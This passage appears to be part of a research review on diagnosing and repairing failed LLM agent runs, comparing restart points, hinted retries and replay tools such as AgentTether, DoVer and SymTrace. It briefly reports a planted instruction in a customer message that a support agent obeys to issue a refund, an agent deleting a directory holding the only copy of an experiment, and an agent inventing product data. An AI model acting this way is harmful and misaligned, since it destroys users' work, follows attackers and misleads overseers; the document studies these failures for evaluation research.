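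Four OpenAI models then read the 47 runs and looked for the first mistake as Rahman and colleagues define it. Of their 188 answers, 162 named a step and 26 said there was no mistake. To measure how much the agent's success rate dropped at a labelled step, Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations from just before it and 16 from just after. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the continuations from after the step succeeded at least as often as those from before it. Only 7 answers named the decisive step, and 43 named a step after the point of no return. With the smaller model, the success rate did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive one.

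In one such run, the agent had to fix the spacing of nested figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the relevant code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, having decided that the problem was elsewhere in the code, it ran a harmless file search, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. Three of the judges named step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong theory in full. The fourth named step 49, a test run that passed.

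The figure of 7 out of 188 is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the step they had to match was itself uncertain. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the decisive step exactly in only 28% of trials, so even a perfect judge would often have missed the step the procedure picked.

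The 66% figure is more reliable, but it also needs careful interpretation. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 40% to 30% would not show up about a third of the time. Labels after the point of no return could hardly show a drop, because little value was left to lose. The judges also did better than chance. The steps within one step of the best judge's label contained 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% for a random step. All four judges were language models, so the result does not transfer directly to human labels. One human annotator read 40 of the runs, and the value did not drop at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

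A more basic limitation is that a fix can be useful even at a step where the drop is small. Prefix values compare an action with what the same agent usually does in the same position, so a habitual error produces only a small drop. Suppose the shop's agent opens the outdated page 90% of the time and then always refuses the refund, but always grants it after opening the current page. Its chance of success is 10% before it opens the outdated page and zero afterwards, a drop of only 10 points. Making it open the current page would raise its chance from 10% to 100%.

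For the same reason, the point of no return applies only to an agent that continues without help. It differs from the first fatal step in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, after which even the best possible actions could not make the task succeed.

### Restarting at measured and labelled steps

Shen and colleagues also asked whether measured values or labels better indicate when to abandon a run and restart. A restart begins the whole task again with only the remaining steps and no diagnosis. For each failed run, they found the first step at which restarting had a success rate at least 10 points higher than continuing. To estimate the success rate of a restart, they counted how many of the task's original eight runs succeeded within the number of steps remaining.

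| When to restart | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 57% |
| Decisive step | 56% |
| Point of no return | 53% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |
| Step labelled by a judge | 36% to 41% |

This comparison favours the measured restart points. It assumes that a policy based on measured values never restarts a run that was going to succeed, while one based on a judge's labels restarts successful runs as often as the judge finds mistakes in them. GPT-6.1 Sol found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting such a run lowered success by 46 points on average. Since 44% of runs succeed, these false alarms would lower overall success by about 16 points (0.44 × 0.8 × 46). The net loss with this judge was 4 points, so restarting the failed runs at its labels must have gained roughly 12 points, nearly as much as the 13 gained at the measured restart points.

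The labels therefore do poorly largely because the judge can't tell failing runs from successful ones. A developer who already knows that a run failed doesn't have this problem. But an early restart can succeed without any diagnosis, so the gain on failed runs isn't evidence that the judge found the cause.

Real restarts supported the estimate for the measured points. In 240 new runs, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, slightly below the predicted 45% but well above the 26% expected from continuing. Measuring a curve takes far too much compute to decide on one restart, so the curve is mainly useful as a reference for signals that take less. Shen and colleagues ranked several signals by how much of the loss they located and by how well they agreed with other judges' labels. The two rankings were only moderately related. The small model GPT-6 Luna came first on agreement and fourth on the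 loss located.

### What labels offer that reruns do not

Labels take much less work to produce than prefix-value curves. The experts who annotated MP-Bench needed about 14 minutes for a run from an automatically generated system and 31 minutes for one from a hand-built system. They needed only the log, whereas Shen and colleagues had to rebuild the software environment and still could not reproduce about a quarter of the runs. Annotators can also study tasks that an agent never solves, where there is no drop in prefix value to find. These may be the tasks its developers most want to understand.

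A labeled step with an explanation can help a person even if that step is a poor place to restart. In the Matplotlib run, step 17 shows what the agent wrongly believed. The file search at step 6 looks harmless without that context.

Some correct diagnoses lead to no repair because the cause of the failure lies outside the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether language models could distinguish agents' errors from defects in the benchmark tasks, and the best setup came close to human agreement. If a task's tests reject a correct answer, no legitimate change to the agent will make it pass. A closed-loop test would therefore give no credit for diagnosing the defect, although the diagnosis identifies what the benchmark's developers need to fix.

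Labels can also raise success rates indirectly. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Compared with a single attempt, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Some of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from, but Scout also chose better than much larger models did. The experiment shows that the labels are useful for identifying sound runs, but it didn't test whether any diagnosis leads to a repair.

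Finally, annotators can report damage that the checker misses. One agent in the same study ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build worked, so the checker recorded a success. A closed-loop test that starts from failed runs would not have examined this run.

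## Retrying the whole task with the diagnosis as a hint

The simplest way to act on a diagnosis is to add it to the agent's prompt and restart the task. The online shop's developers would reset the order database, add a hint such as "check the date of any policy page before relying on it", and let the agent handle the refund again. This requires only the task's starting state, so it works even when the log of the failed run is too incomplete to resume from. But because the agent makes every decision again, the retry can succeed for reasons unrelated to the hint.

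### Choosing the controls

Four controls help to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the other effects of retrying:

| Control | What the agent receives before the retry | What could explain its recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Nothing new | A fresh attempt |
| Content-free note | A general request to try again carefully | A fresh attempt, or extra care |
| Outcome message | The checker's verdict, such as "no refund in the database" | The above, or knowing that the run failed |
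| Self-critique | Advice the agent writes after reading its own failed run | The above, or any reflection on the run |

Each control should match the hinted retry in number of attempts, step limit and budget of tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure a model's input and output). If the experimenter stops retrying a task once the checker accepts the result, they have to do so in every condition.

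An evaluation that compares the diagnosis against self-critique still needs a blind retry. An agent with some feedback may do worse than an agent with none, so self-critique isn't necessarily the stricter test.

### AgentTether on customer-service tasks

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a diagnosis with three of these controls. Its agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of 261 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, airline and bank. Every condition started from these failed runs, and the agent retried each task up to three times, stopping at the first success.

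AgentTether first turns the failed run into a graph. Each node is one decision with its result, and links join consecutive decisions and decisions that share something, such as a record or an error message. Two detectors then look for unusual regions of the graph. One learned normal behaviour from 21,143 successful runs, mostly by coding and command-line agents. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the unusual regions and writes the cause, the turning point and some advice, which becomes the hint. The system also records which problems earlier retries have fixed. The full version also monitors the retry and inserts reminders when the agent repeats itself or departs from the advice.

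| Condition | Shop (26 failures) | Airline (14) | Bank (83) | All (123) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 (43.1%) | 1,376,000 |
| Outcome message | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 (39.0%) | 1,387,000 |
| Self-critique | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 (44.7%) | 1,356,000 |
| Diagnosis as a hint | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 (60.2%) | 1,153,000 |
| Diagnosis and reminders | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 (69.1%) | 1,197,000 |

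The hint raised the recovery rate by 17.1 percentage points over a blind retry, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. Of the 21 additional tasks recovered, 17 were banking tasks. In the shop, blind retries had already recovered 23 of the 26 failures, so a diagnosis could add at most three. The banking result also held for a second agent, built on GPT-5.4. Retries with the hint recovered 52 of its 86 failed tasks, and blind retries recovered 15.

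Neither simpler kind of feedback clearly beat a blind retry. Self-critique repaired two more tasks and the outcome message five fewer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the message may have directed the agent towards surface symptoms, but a difference of five tasks could easily be chance. In one banking task where self-critique failed, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account, but it left the amount out of the deposit request. When it reviewed its run, it blamed the account information and then sent the same incomplete request again.

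The experiment doesn't control for the use of a second model. DeepSeek wrote the diagnoses while the agent wrote its own critiques, so some of the gain could come from having another model read the run. Having DeepSeek give advice from the plain log would have tested this. The closest substitute is a version of the full system without the trained detector. It repaired only 57 tasks, four more than blind retries, even though it still had DeepSeek's analysis, the other detector, the record of earlier fixes and the reminders. Those components therefore probably don't explain the gain on their own.

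The trained detector's large effect is harder to explain. On banking failures, the step AgentTether ranked most suspicious was a median of 5.5 steps from the first violated requirement, hardly better than the 6.0 steps for a simple rule that favours recent steps. The wider regions that DeepSeek read contained that violation in 56 of 78 cases. Perhaps a rough location is enough, but the paper gives no comparable figure for the version without the detector.

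DeepSeek also received evidence about how the outcome had failed, but the paper doesn't specify how detailed it was. If this evidence included the checker's list of required actions, the hint may have contained part of the answer. AgentTether limits this problem by leaving exact values out of its hints, but a real shop that had wrongly refused a refund wouldn't have even the name of the missing action.

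Agents also stop following hints as a retry goes on, and the reminders address this weakness. Zhao and colleagues extracted the specific instructions from the hints in 173 retries and recorded when the agent first broke one. In 71% of the retries, the agent had not broken any instruction after five steps. That share fell below half around step 13.

With reminders, the agent solved 13 banking tasks that it had failed with the hint alone, but failed three that it had solved with the hint alone. The system intervened about 29 times per task in the three failures, compared with 11 in the 13 successes. Repeated warnings about a required action may have led the agent to keep replanning instead of carrying it out.

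### Studies without a blind retry

An earlier paper from the same group, *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), controls for the second model but has no blind retry. It tests PROBE, a tool that combines several kinds of runtime record into a diagnosis. Agents built on Qwen3.5-Plus had failed 257 tasks in software repair, office workflows and cloud-service maintenance, and each task got one more attempt:

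- With only the checker's verdict, 6 retries succeeded (2.3%).
- With a summary of the run, 24 succeeded (9.3%). This result was the same for logs from two different monitoring tools.
- With a PROBE diagnosis, 56 succeeded (21.8%).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summaries and the diagnoses, so the 12.5-point difference between them isn't due to a more capable writer. The experiment has no blind retry, but this probably matters little. If the verdict had about as little effect as it did in the AgentTether experiment, very few of these tasks would have succeeded on a blind retry.

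PROBE's hints specify what to revisit, what to do, how to check the result and when not to stop. In one cloud-service task, users could not register because a configuration file pointed to the wrong port, and the agent submitted its work without testing registration. The hint was to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, try registering again and submit only after that worked. On the 49 cloud-service tasks, PROBE and one of the summary conditions identified the cause equally often (44.9%), but the agent repaired 15 with PROBE's hints and 8 with the summaries. So the form of the advice may matter as well as the cause it names, although a difference of seven tasks is weak evidence.

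Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage on GAIA in *AgentDebugX*. Their tool generates two independent hypotheses about which step was at fault and compares them if they disagree. Rerunning each of 73 failed tasks once with the tool's diagnosis fixed 13 of them, compared with 4 to 6 for three self-correction methods. Vaughan (2026), in *AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap*, identifies these methods as Reflexion (the self-critique method in the AgentTether experiment), CRITIC and AutoManual.

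Overall accuracy rose from 55.8% without a retry to 63.6% with the tool. The percentages imply a set of 165 tasks, so the tool solved seven more tasks than the best self-correction method, or about 4 points of overall accuracy. The reported comparison doesn't include blind retries, but the tool's advantage over them may be similar, since self-critique did about as well as a blind retry in the AgentTether experiment.

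### How much detail to put in the hint

Yang and colleagues varied the content of the hint. Their diagnoses are causal error graphs, which link each error in a run to the later errors and the final failure it contributed to. They took the hints from reference graphs that two AI annotators had agreed on, rather than from the diagnostic tool the paper introduces. The experiment therefore tests what a good diagnosis might achieve, but doesn't measure how well that tool works.

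GLM-4.6 retried each task once after one of four hints. The first was a content-free note. The second described only the final failure, which in the shop example would be the customer not getting a refund they were owed. The third described every error that contributed to the failure, such as opening an outdated page and applying its thirty-day limit. The fourth included only errors with a high or medium "repair value", an estimate of how much correcting each one would help.

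| Hint | Tau2Bench, customer service (36 failures) | BrowseComp, web research (29) | SWE-bench, coding (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free note | 28 (77.8%) | 2 (6.9%) | 5 (14.3%) |
| Final failure | 33 (91.7%) | 3 (10.3%) | 6 (17.1%) |
| All contributing errors | 29 (80.6%) | 5 (17.2%) | 6 (17.1%) |
| Priority errors only | 30 (83.3%) | 5 (17.2%) | 3 (8.6%) |

Yang and colleagues call these results directional, which is fair, because the largest gain over the content-free note is five tasks. Even if the hint with that gain had rescued exactly five tasks and harmed none, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

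The best level of detail differed between benchmarks, but so did what counted as a retry. On Tau2Bench, the agent actually ran again in the simulator, with the hint added to its policy instructions. Yang and colleagues suggest that naming the final failure gave it a concrete target. There was little room for improvement, because only eight tasks remained unsolved with the content-free note. The failures came from *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran GLM-4.6 on each benchmark and sampled 50 failures at random, without checking whether the agent would fail again. Many of the Tau2Bench failures were probably bad luck. For 10 of the 36, the reference graph contained no causal errors, so it is unclear what the more detailed hints could have contained.

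On BrowseComp, the model reread the failed run along with the hint and gave a new answer, but it could not search again. If the original searches had never found the page with the answer, a hint that they had missed it would be correct but useless. Hints about specific errors could still help where the evidence was in the log and the agent had misread it, which may be why these hints did slightly better than hints that only named the failure. The low recovery rates don't show how much the same hints would help an agent that could search again.

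In the SWE-bench retry, the model also gave a single answer. It received the bug description and the files the real fix had changed, then wrote a patch without running any code. Every condition supplied the right files, so a diagnosis that the agent had edited the wrong file could add no new information.

Formatting affected the results too. After the content-free note, 13 of the 35 patches could not be merged into the code. The hint about the final failure led to patches about three times as long, and 19 of 35 could not be merged. Among the patches that did merge, 5 of 22 passed the tests after the note and 6 of 16 after the hint. The hint may have improved the content of some patches while making them harder to merge, but the numbers are too small to tell.

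The priority hint did worst on SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that it left out context the model needed for a complete patch. But the model solved only two fewer tasks with it than with the content-free note, so the hint may have done no harm.

### Paying for the diagnosis

A hinted retry uses tokens twice, first for the diagnosis and then for the new attempt. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) gave the retry the same step and token limits as the original run, but didn't count the diagnosis towards them. The diagnosis took 5,200 tokens on average with GPT-5 and 8,400 with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper reports that coding agents succeeded more often with the diagnosis at the start of the prompt, with every model tested. It is unclear whether the "unassisted baseline" was a fresh attempt or the original run, which had failed by definition.

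Excluding the tokens used for the diagnosis makes sense when testing whether its information helps, because agents with and without the hint then have the same number of tokens for the task. A developer with a fixed budget, however, must choose between a diagnosis and more attempts. To compare those options, the control should get as many extra tokens as the diagnosis used.

Counting the tokens used by the diagnosis can reverse the result. Suppose an attempt and a diagnosis each use 50,000 tokens, and a plain retry succeeds 30% of the time while a hinted retry succeeds 45% of the time. If the diagnosis tokens don't count, the hint raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. If they do, the control gets two plain retries, and at least one of them succeeds 51% of the time if the retries are independent. The developer would then do better without the diagnosis. In practice the second retry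 would add less than this, because some failures recur on every attempt.

When Li and colleagues tested how well CodeTracer located errors, it used 31,100 to 56,800 tokens per run, depending on the model, which is several times the amount they give for the retry experiment. The lightest coding agent in the study averaged 44,600 tokens per task, so a diagnosis at the upper end would use more tokens than another attempt by that agent. However, a different table in the paper, which apparently counts tokens another way, gives an average of 266,000 or more for a full run, and by that count even the longest diagnosis would use fewer tokens than a retry.

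AgentTether's gain doesn't depend on this choice. Its token counts include the calls to DeepSeek, and the hinted condition still used 16% fewer tokens than blind retries, because tasks that succeeded early needed no further attempts. The counts leave out training the detector, but that happens only once.

### Successful retries and uncorrected errors

With a blind retry as the comparison and equal budgets, this design can show that a diagnosis is more useful in practice than running the agent again without one. But success doesn't establish that the agent corrected the recorded error, because the restarted run may never reach the situation where that error occurred. For example, the shop's agent might respond to the hint about dates by wording its search differently, so that the current policy comes up first.

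PROBE's retries sometimes succeeded after a wrong diagnosis, and more often failed after a correct one. Two software engineers had independently reviewed the cause of each failure. In 35 cases, the agent had mishandled the final stage of producing or submitting its work. PROBE identified that type of cause in only 12 of them, but 15 of the retries succeeded, so at least three successes followed a diagnosis that did not match the engineers' judgement. In 83 failures, the agent had not checked its work properly. PROBE recognised this in 81, but only 21 of the 83 retries succeeded.

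An experimenter can get some of the missing evidence by finding the same decision in the second run and checking whether the agent now makes it correctly. Zhao and colleagues list a similar measure for AgentTether, the share of wrong tool actions that later attempts correct, but they report results only for whole tasks. Even a corrected action would not show that the correction made the task succeed, since the agent may have changed many other decisions in the same run. To test whether one correction made the difference, the experimenter has to keep the steps before it unchanged.

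## Restarting a failed run at the suspected step

To test one correction on its own, the online shop's developers would restore the refund run to just after the search at step 2, change what happens at step 3, and let the agent continue. They might replace the action, so that the agent opens the second search result instead of the first, or add an instruction to open the most recent policy. The agent chooses all later steps itself, and the checker looks for the refund as before.

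Restarting at the suspected step rules out some of the lucky recoveries that a retry of the whole task allows. For example, the agent can no longer find the current policy by wording its search differently, because it has already searched.

### What still varies after the restart

A failed run restarted from an early step can succeed even with nothing changed, because the agent redoes much of the run and may act differently. In one failed run that Shen and colleagues studied, a coding agent was trying to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. With nothing changed, six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, as did 20 of 32 from step 7, where the agent had just settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. None of the 16 continuations from step 34, where it applied its mistaken fix, succeeded. A useless hint added at step 5 would therefore appear to repair this run about three times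 in four.

Shah looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which redoing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent decides to obey and then calls the refund tool. Redoing only the tool call comes too late, because the decision to obey is already in the agent's history.

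The outside world can also change between the two runs. In one web task from *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia answered the agent's request in the original run but refused it in the replay because there had been too many requests.

A good fix can also fail just because the resumed run hits the step limit, since it usually gets only the steps that the original had left at the restart point. In the main experiment by Shen and colleagues, 31% of continuations ran out of steps, including 62% of those that resumed runs which had themselves hit the limit.

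Most experimenters restart the run before the error, so that the agent can avoid making it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted just after the error, which is a harder test because the agent has to notice the damage and undo it. They restored 129 such states from real runs and had 12 models continue from them. They demonstrated a working correction for 57 of the errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 had one.

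### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Ming Ma and colleagues built DoVer to restart multi-agent systems before the suspected error. Most of their experiments used Magentic-One, in which one agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan and instructs other agents that browse the web, read files or run code. GPT-4o powered both the agents and the diagnosis. DoVer works in four steps:

1. **Split the run.** A language model finds the steps where the orchestrator made or revised its plan, and cuts the run there. Each piece, called a trial, contains one plan and the attempt to carry it out.
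2. **Form a hypothesis.** For each trial, the model names the agent and step at fault and explains why.
3. **Write a fix.** The model rewrites either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. It can't change the other agents' code or tools.
4. **Continue the run.** The system loads a saved state from the suspected step, inserts the new text and runs to the end. It does this three times for each fix.

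A common reason for uncertain human labels was that the agents had tried several approaches. Splitting the run avoids having to choose a single decisive step. One of the uncertain cases was the run in which the agents first scrolled through NASA's archive of daily astronomy pictures and later tried its calendar. DoVer attributed the first trial's failure to aimless scrolling. It instructed the browsing agent to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 and scan the entries for "city lights" or "horizon". The agents then found the right picture, followed the clue to a building in Chicago, and correctly named its architects.

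Ming Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on the tasks in the hand-built part of Who&When, which come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. They added more tasks from GAIA's easiest level. They also tested DoVer on a different agent system, using GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems.

| Tasks | First attempts that failed | Failures with a fix | Trials with a fix | Success after the fix | Average progress |
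|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 26 of 28 | 23 | 72 | 17.6% | 0% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 26 of 29 | 25 | 99 | 17.6% | +8.8% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 of 45 | 25 | 63 | 27.5% | +15.7% |
| GSMPlus | 214 of 2,400 | 141 | 198 | 49.0% | not measured |

The progress column gives partial credit when a fix does not lead to full success. A language model turns a human-written solution into at most five milestones, and another call counts how many of them each run reached:

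progress = (milestones reached after the fix − milestones reached in the original run) / total milestones

Suppose the refund task had four milestones: find the order, find the current policy, establish that the purchase qualifies, and issue the refund. The original run reached only the first. If the agent found the current policy after the fix but still refused the refund, its progress would be 25%. Progress can also be negative, and the zero average for AssistantBench may mean that some fixes made the agents do worse.

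### Reading DoVer's recovery rates

DoVer's experiments had no control that restarted at the same step with nothing changed, so the recovery rates include runs that would have succeeded on a retry without the fix. On the first attempt, the system solved 91% of the GSMPlus problems, 42% of the additional GAIA tasks and about 9% of the Who&When tasks. Many of the 214 GSMPlus failures may therefore have been bad luck. Recovery was also highest on GSMPlus and lowest on Who&When. Luck would produce this pattern, but so would easier tasks being easier to repair, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the recovery was luck.

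The rates also leave out failures for which DoVer produced no fix, sometimes because the language model failed to detect any error. This exclusion removed 73 of the 214 failures on GSMPlus.

DoVer's prompts also included the correct answer to each task, both when the language model diagnosed the failure and when it wrote the fix. The second prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer, but a model that has the answer can still steer the agents towards the right source. Developers of agents in real use would not have the answer to put in the prompt.

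For comparison, Ming Ma and colleagues tried two self-correction methods on the 26 failures from the GAIA part of Who&When. In one, the language model criticised the final answer and then rewrote it. In the other, it sent the criticism to the agents as a new message, and they ran for one more round. Neither method repaired any of the failures. Ming Ma and colleagues argue that feedback at the end comes too late, after a long and confusing run. That may be right, but neither method went back to an earlier step, and DoVer had far more chances. It ran three continuations for each of 99 trials, or about 12 for every failure it tried to repair. A closer comparison would give the same general criticism at DoVer's restart points, with the same number of continuations.

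Replacing GPT-4o as the diagnosing model had a modest effect. On the same GAIA tasks, 16.9% of continuations succeeded with fixes from the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and 11.3% with fixes from Qwen3-8B. Small models may diagnose these failures nearly as well as GPT-4o, or part of the recovery may not depend on the diagnosis.

### When the agent does not carry out the fix

Whether the agent carried out the fix is called compliance. GPT-5 judged it for each of DoVer's continuations, and the three results together gave each trial one of four verdicts:

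| Verdict | Result of the three continuations | AssistantBench | GAIA | GAIA, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeed | 11 (15%) | 16 (16%) | 22 (35%) |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the fix and gain a milestone | 3 (4%) | 5 (5%) | 8 (13%) |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the fix without such a gain | 10 (14%) | 21 (21%) | 15 (24%) |
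| Inconclusive | Anything else | 48 (67%) | 57 (58%) | 18 (29%) |

In one partially validated case, the agents had to find when Apple's share price first passed $50. The fix sent them to a suitable source of historical prices, but script errors and the need for an access key stopped them from getting the data.

The rules require a compliance check only when the fix fails, so two lucky successes count as validation even if the agent ignored the fix. The definitions of partial validation and refutation also overlap. Partial validation requires a gain of 20%, while a refuted diagnosis has a gain that "does not exceed 20%", so a gain of exactly one milestone out of five fits both.

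Many trials were inconclusive because DoVer can change only what the orchestrator writes. A better instruction doesn't help if the browsing agent lacks a tool it needs, as when it could not jump to the bottom of a page. This probably happened more often on the harder tasks, which had about twice the share of inconclusive trials. Some trials were inconclusive because the three continuations disagreed. One might follow the fix and make progress, another might follow it without making progress, and the third might ignore it.

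The share of validated diagnoses should be calculated over all trials, including the inconclusive ones, because a developer who acts on a diagnosis gets inconclusive results too, and a fix that the agent can't carry out has not helped. Dropping the inconclusive trials would raise the share from 16% to 38% (16 of 42) for the GAIA part of Who&When and from 15% to 46% (11 of 24) for the AssistantBench part.

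Dropping the runs that didn't follow a hint can make a useless hint look effective. Suppose the shop has 100 failed refunds, and the fix is a hint to open the most recent policy. The agent can follow the hint in only 50 of these runs, because the search results in the other 50 don't show dates. The runs with dates are also easier, and 30 of them would recover after an unchanged restart, compared with 10 of the others. If the hint has no effect, 40% of the runs recover with or without it. But if the experimenter keeps only the runs that followed the hint, 60% recover, compared with 40% of the control group, and the hint seems to add 20 percentage points. The control group has no hint to follow, so there is no matching set of runs to remove from it.

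The safer comparison includes every run that received the fix and reports compliance separately. The effect among runs that can follow the fix is the overall effect divided by the difference in compliance between runs with and without the fix. If a hint raises recovery by 10 points and half of the runs follow it, while none would have done the same thing without it, the effect on those runs is 20 points. This assumes the hint has no effect on runs that don't follow it, which would be false if an agent used up its remaining steps trying to obey an impossible instruction.

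### Recording and replaying runs with SymTrace

DoVer resumes from saved states, while SymTrace, introduced in *Repair or Resample?*, rebuilds the state by replaying the run. SymTrace records every language model request and tool call in the original run, along with the results and their order. To restart, it launches the system from the beginning and checks each request or call before the chosen step against the recording. If it matches, SymTrace returns the recorded result without calling the model or tool again. A mismatch stops the replay. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds any repair instruction, and from then on the model and tools respond live. The agents therefore see the same results before the restart as in the original run, but the websites they used may be in a different state.

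The study applied SymTrace to a new dataset, SymFail. Three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) each attempted 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three annotators independently marked the earliest step in each failed run where someone could have acted on the problem. They also recorded its symptoms: a broken task constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, or a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. All three chose the same step in 74% of the runs, and a fourth annotator made the final decision.

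The first experiment tested how often the same failure recurred without any attempt to repair it. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its randomness setting at zero. For each failure, the experimenters reran the whole task three times and restarted it from the labelled step three times. Language-model judges then decided whether each new run had failed in the same way.

| | Attempts with the same failure | Failures that recurred in all three attempts |
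|---|---|---|
| Whole task rerun | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Restart at the labelled step | 80.78% | 52.43% |

Holding the earlier steps constant therefore made the failure more repeatable, but almost a fifth of the restarts still turned out differently. Errors by the judges explain a small part of this variation. A manual check of 72 judgements suggested that up to 7% were wrong or doubtful.

The improvement was limited partly because most restarts came near the beginning. In 71% of the failures, the replay reused only two or three recorded events, so it differed little from a full rerun. Repeatability improved by about 10 points for these failures and 26 points where the replay reused at least nine events. Holding the earlier steps fixed therefore improves repeatability more in long runs.

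A rerun can avoid the original failure and still fail in a new way. About 32% of the full reruns did not show the same failure, but three blind reruns repaired only 6.90% of the failures, so most of that 32% must have failed differently.

### Suspicious, random and last steps

The second experiment tested repair methods on the same 536 failures. The whole-task methods had up to three attempts each, while the methods that restarted partway through had one.

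| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rerun | 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Self-reflection | 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Critic's feedback | 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Restart at the last event | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Restart at a random event | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Restart at a suspicious event | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

To find a suspicious event, the system first applies fixed rules that check each event for symptoms, such as a repeated request or an answer given without evidence. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom. The system restarts the run at the first event whose combined score reaches a threshold, and gives the agent an instruction that names the symptoms and quotes the evidence. Unlike DoVer's diagnoser, neither the rules nor the model has access to the correct answer. When the run was restarted at a random event or the last event, the agent received only a general request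 to recheck the task and that step.

Restarting at a suspicious event worked best in all three systems. It repaired 94 failures that the blind reruns did not, and missed 23 that they repaired. It is hard to attribute the whole difference to resampling, because the blind reruns had three attempts and redid every decision in each.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the location and the guidance changed together. The study did not include the general request at suspicious events or the specific instruction at random ones. Restarting at the last event is also a weak control, because there may be little left to redo except the final answer. Restarting at the first event above the threshold may leave more of the run to redo than restarting at a random event. Restarts at suspicious events used 1,328 calls to the model's programming interface (API) in total, compared with 822 for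 random events, although some of the extra calls may have gone to the diagnosis.

The suspicion score only weakly predicted which repairs would work. Repairs succeeded for 24% of the 78 failures that scored at least 0.95, and for 19% of the rest. The unchanged restarts in the first experiment could have served as another control, but the study reports only how often they reproduced the failure, not how often they succeeded.

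The comparison with whole-task methods has weaknesses too. Self-reflection and the critic's feedback used only the final answer from the failed run, and the "critic" was fixed advice to check assumptions and evidence. The blind reruns must have included more than 1,500 attempts, since 499 failures remained after three attempts each, but the study reports only 1,021 API calls for them. Either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended without a call. If the attempts did end without a call, 6.90% probably understates what three proper reruns would achieve.

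The prompt for the whole-task methods may have discouraged the agents from doing the work, because it asked for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed. In one failed run printed in the paper, an agent invented two products and their prices, then said it would need to visit the shop's administration page to get the real data. Telling the agent that its answer lacks evidence might correct this habit without any deeper diagnosis.

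Some of the failures may have been impossible to repair legitimately. In two of the four runs printed in the paper, the shop's web address was an unfilled placeholder. One agent tried to open it, got an error, added "https://" and got another error. No better decision at that step would have given it access to the shop. The study doesn't report how many of the 536 failures had this problem.

### Interrupting a run before it fails

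The suspicious-event method is meant to interrupt an agent mid-run, before anyone knows whether the run will fail. The experiment tested it only on failed runs, and it flagged all 536. If it also flags most successful runs, it will raise task success only if it repairs more runs than it breaks.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula. Let *p* be the share of interrupted runs that would otherwise fail, *r* the share of those failures that the interruption repairs, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Interruption helps only if

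p > d / (r + d)

In *Repair or Resample?*, 52% of the unchanged reruns of successful runs failed, which suggests how high *d* could be. If an interruption were as disruptive as a full rerun and repaired 20% of failures, it would help only if more than 72% of the interrupted runs were going to fail. The three systems in that study failed on 89% of their tasks, so they would still benefit, but a system that fails on 40% would get worse if the method interrupted every run. Restarting partway through may be less disruptive than a full rerun because it keeps the earlier steps.

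In the experiments behind the formula, interruptions consistently lowered performance where agents already did well. They helped modestly where agents usually failed, and the estimated gain there was only 1 to 3 percentage points even with an ideal critic.

### Success with the error still in place

Even when the earlier steps are held fixed, an agent can pass the checker without correcting the error. The blind rerun that answered the Chicago snow question without the weather records is one example. Dokme and colleagues measured how often something similar happens.

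They scored error correction separately from task success. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place. In some, a duplicate payment remained. A checker for the online shop could also pass a run with an uncorrected error if it checked for a refund of the right amount but not for a second refund to the same customer.

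An agent can also correct the error and still not recover. Dokme and colleagues studied 18 errors in simulated customer service, each with a demonstrated correction. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of them but never recovered completely, while GPT-6.1 Sol recovered completely from 13. A complete recovery required finishing the task, following the company's policies and telling the user about the error, so Llama may still have finished some of the tasks.

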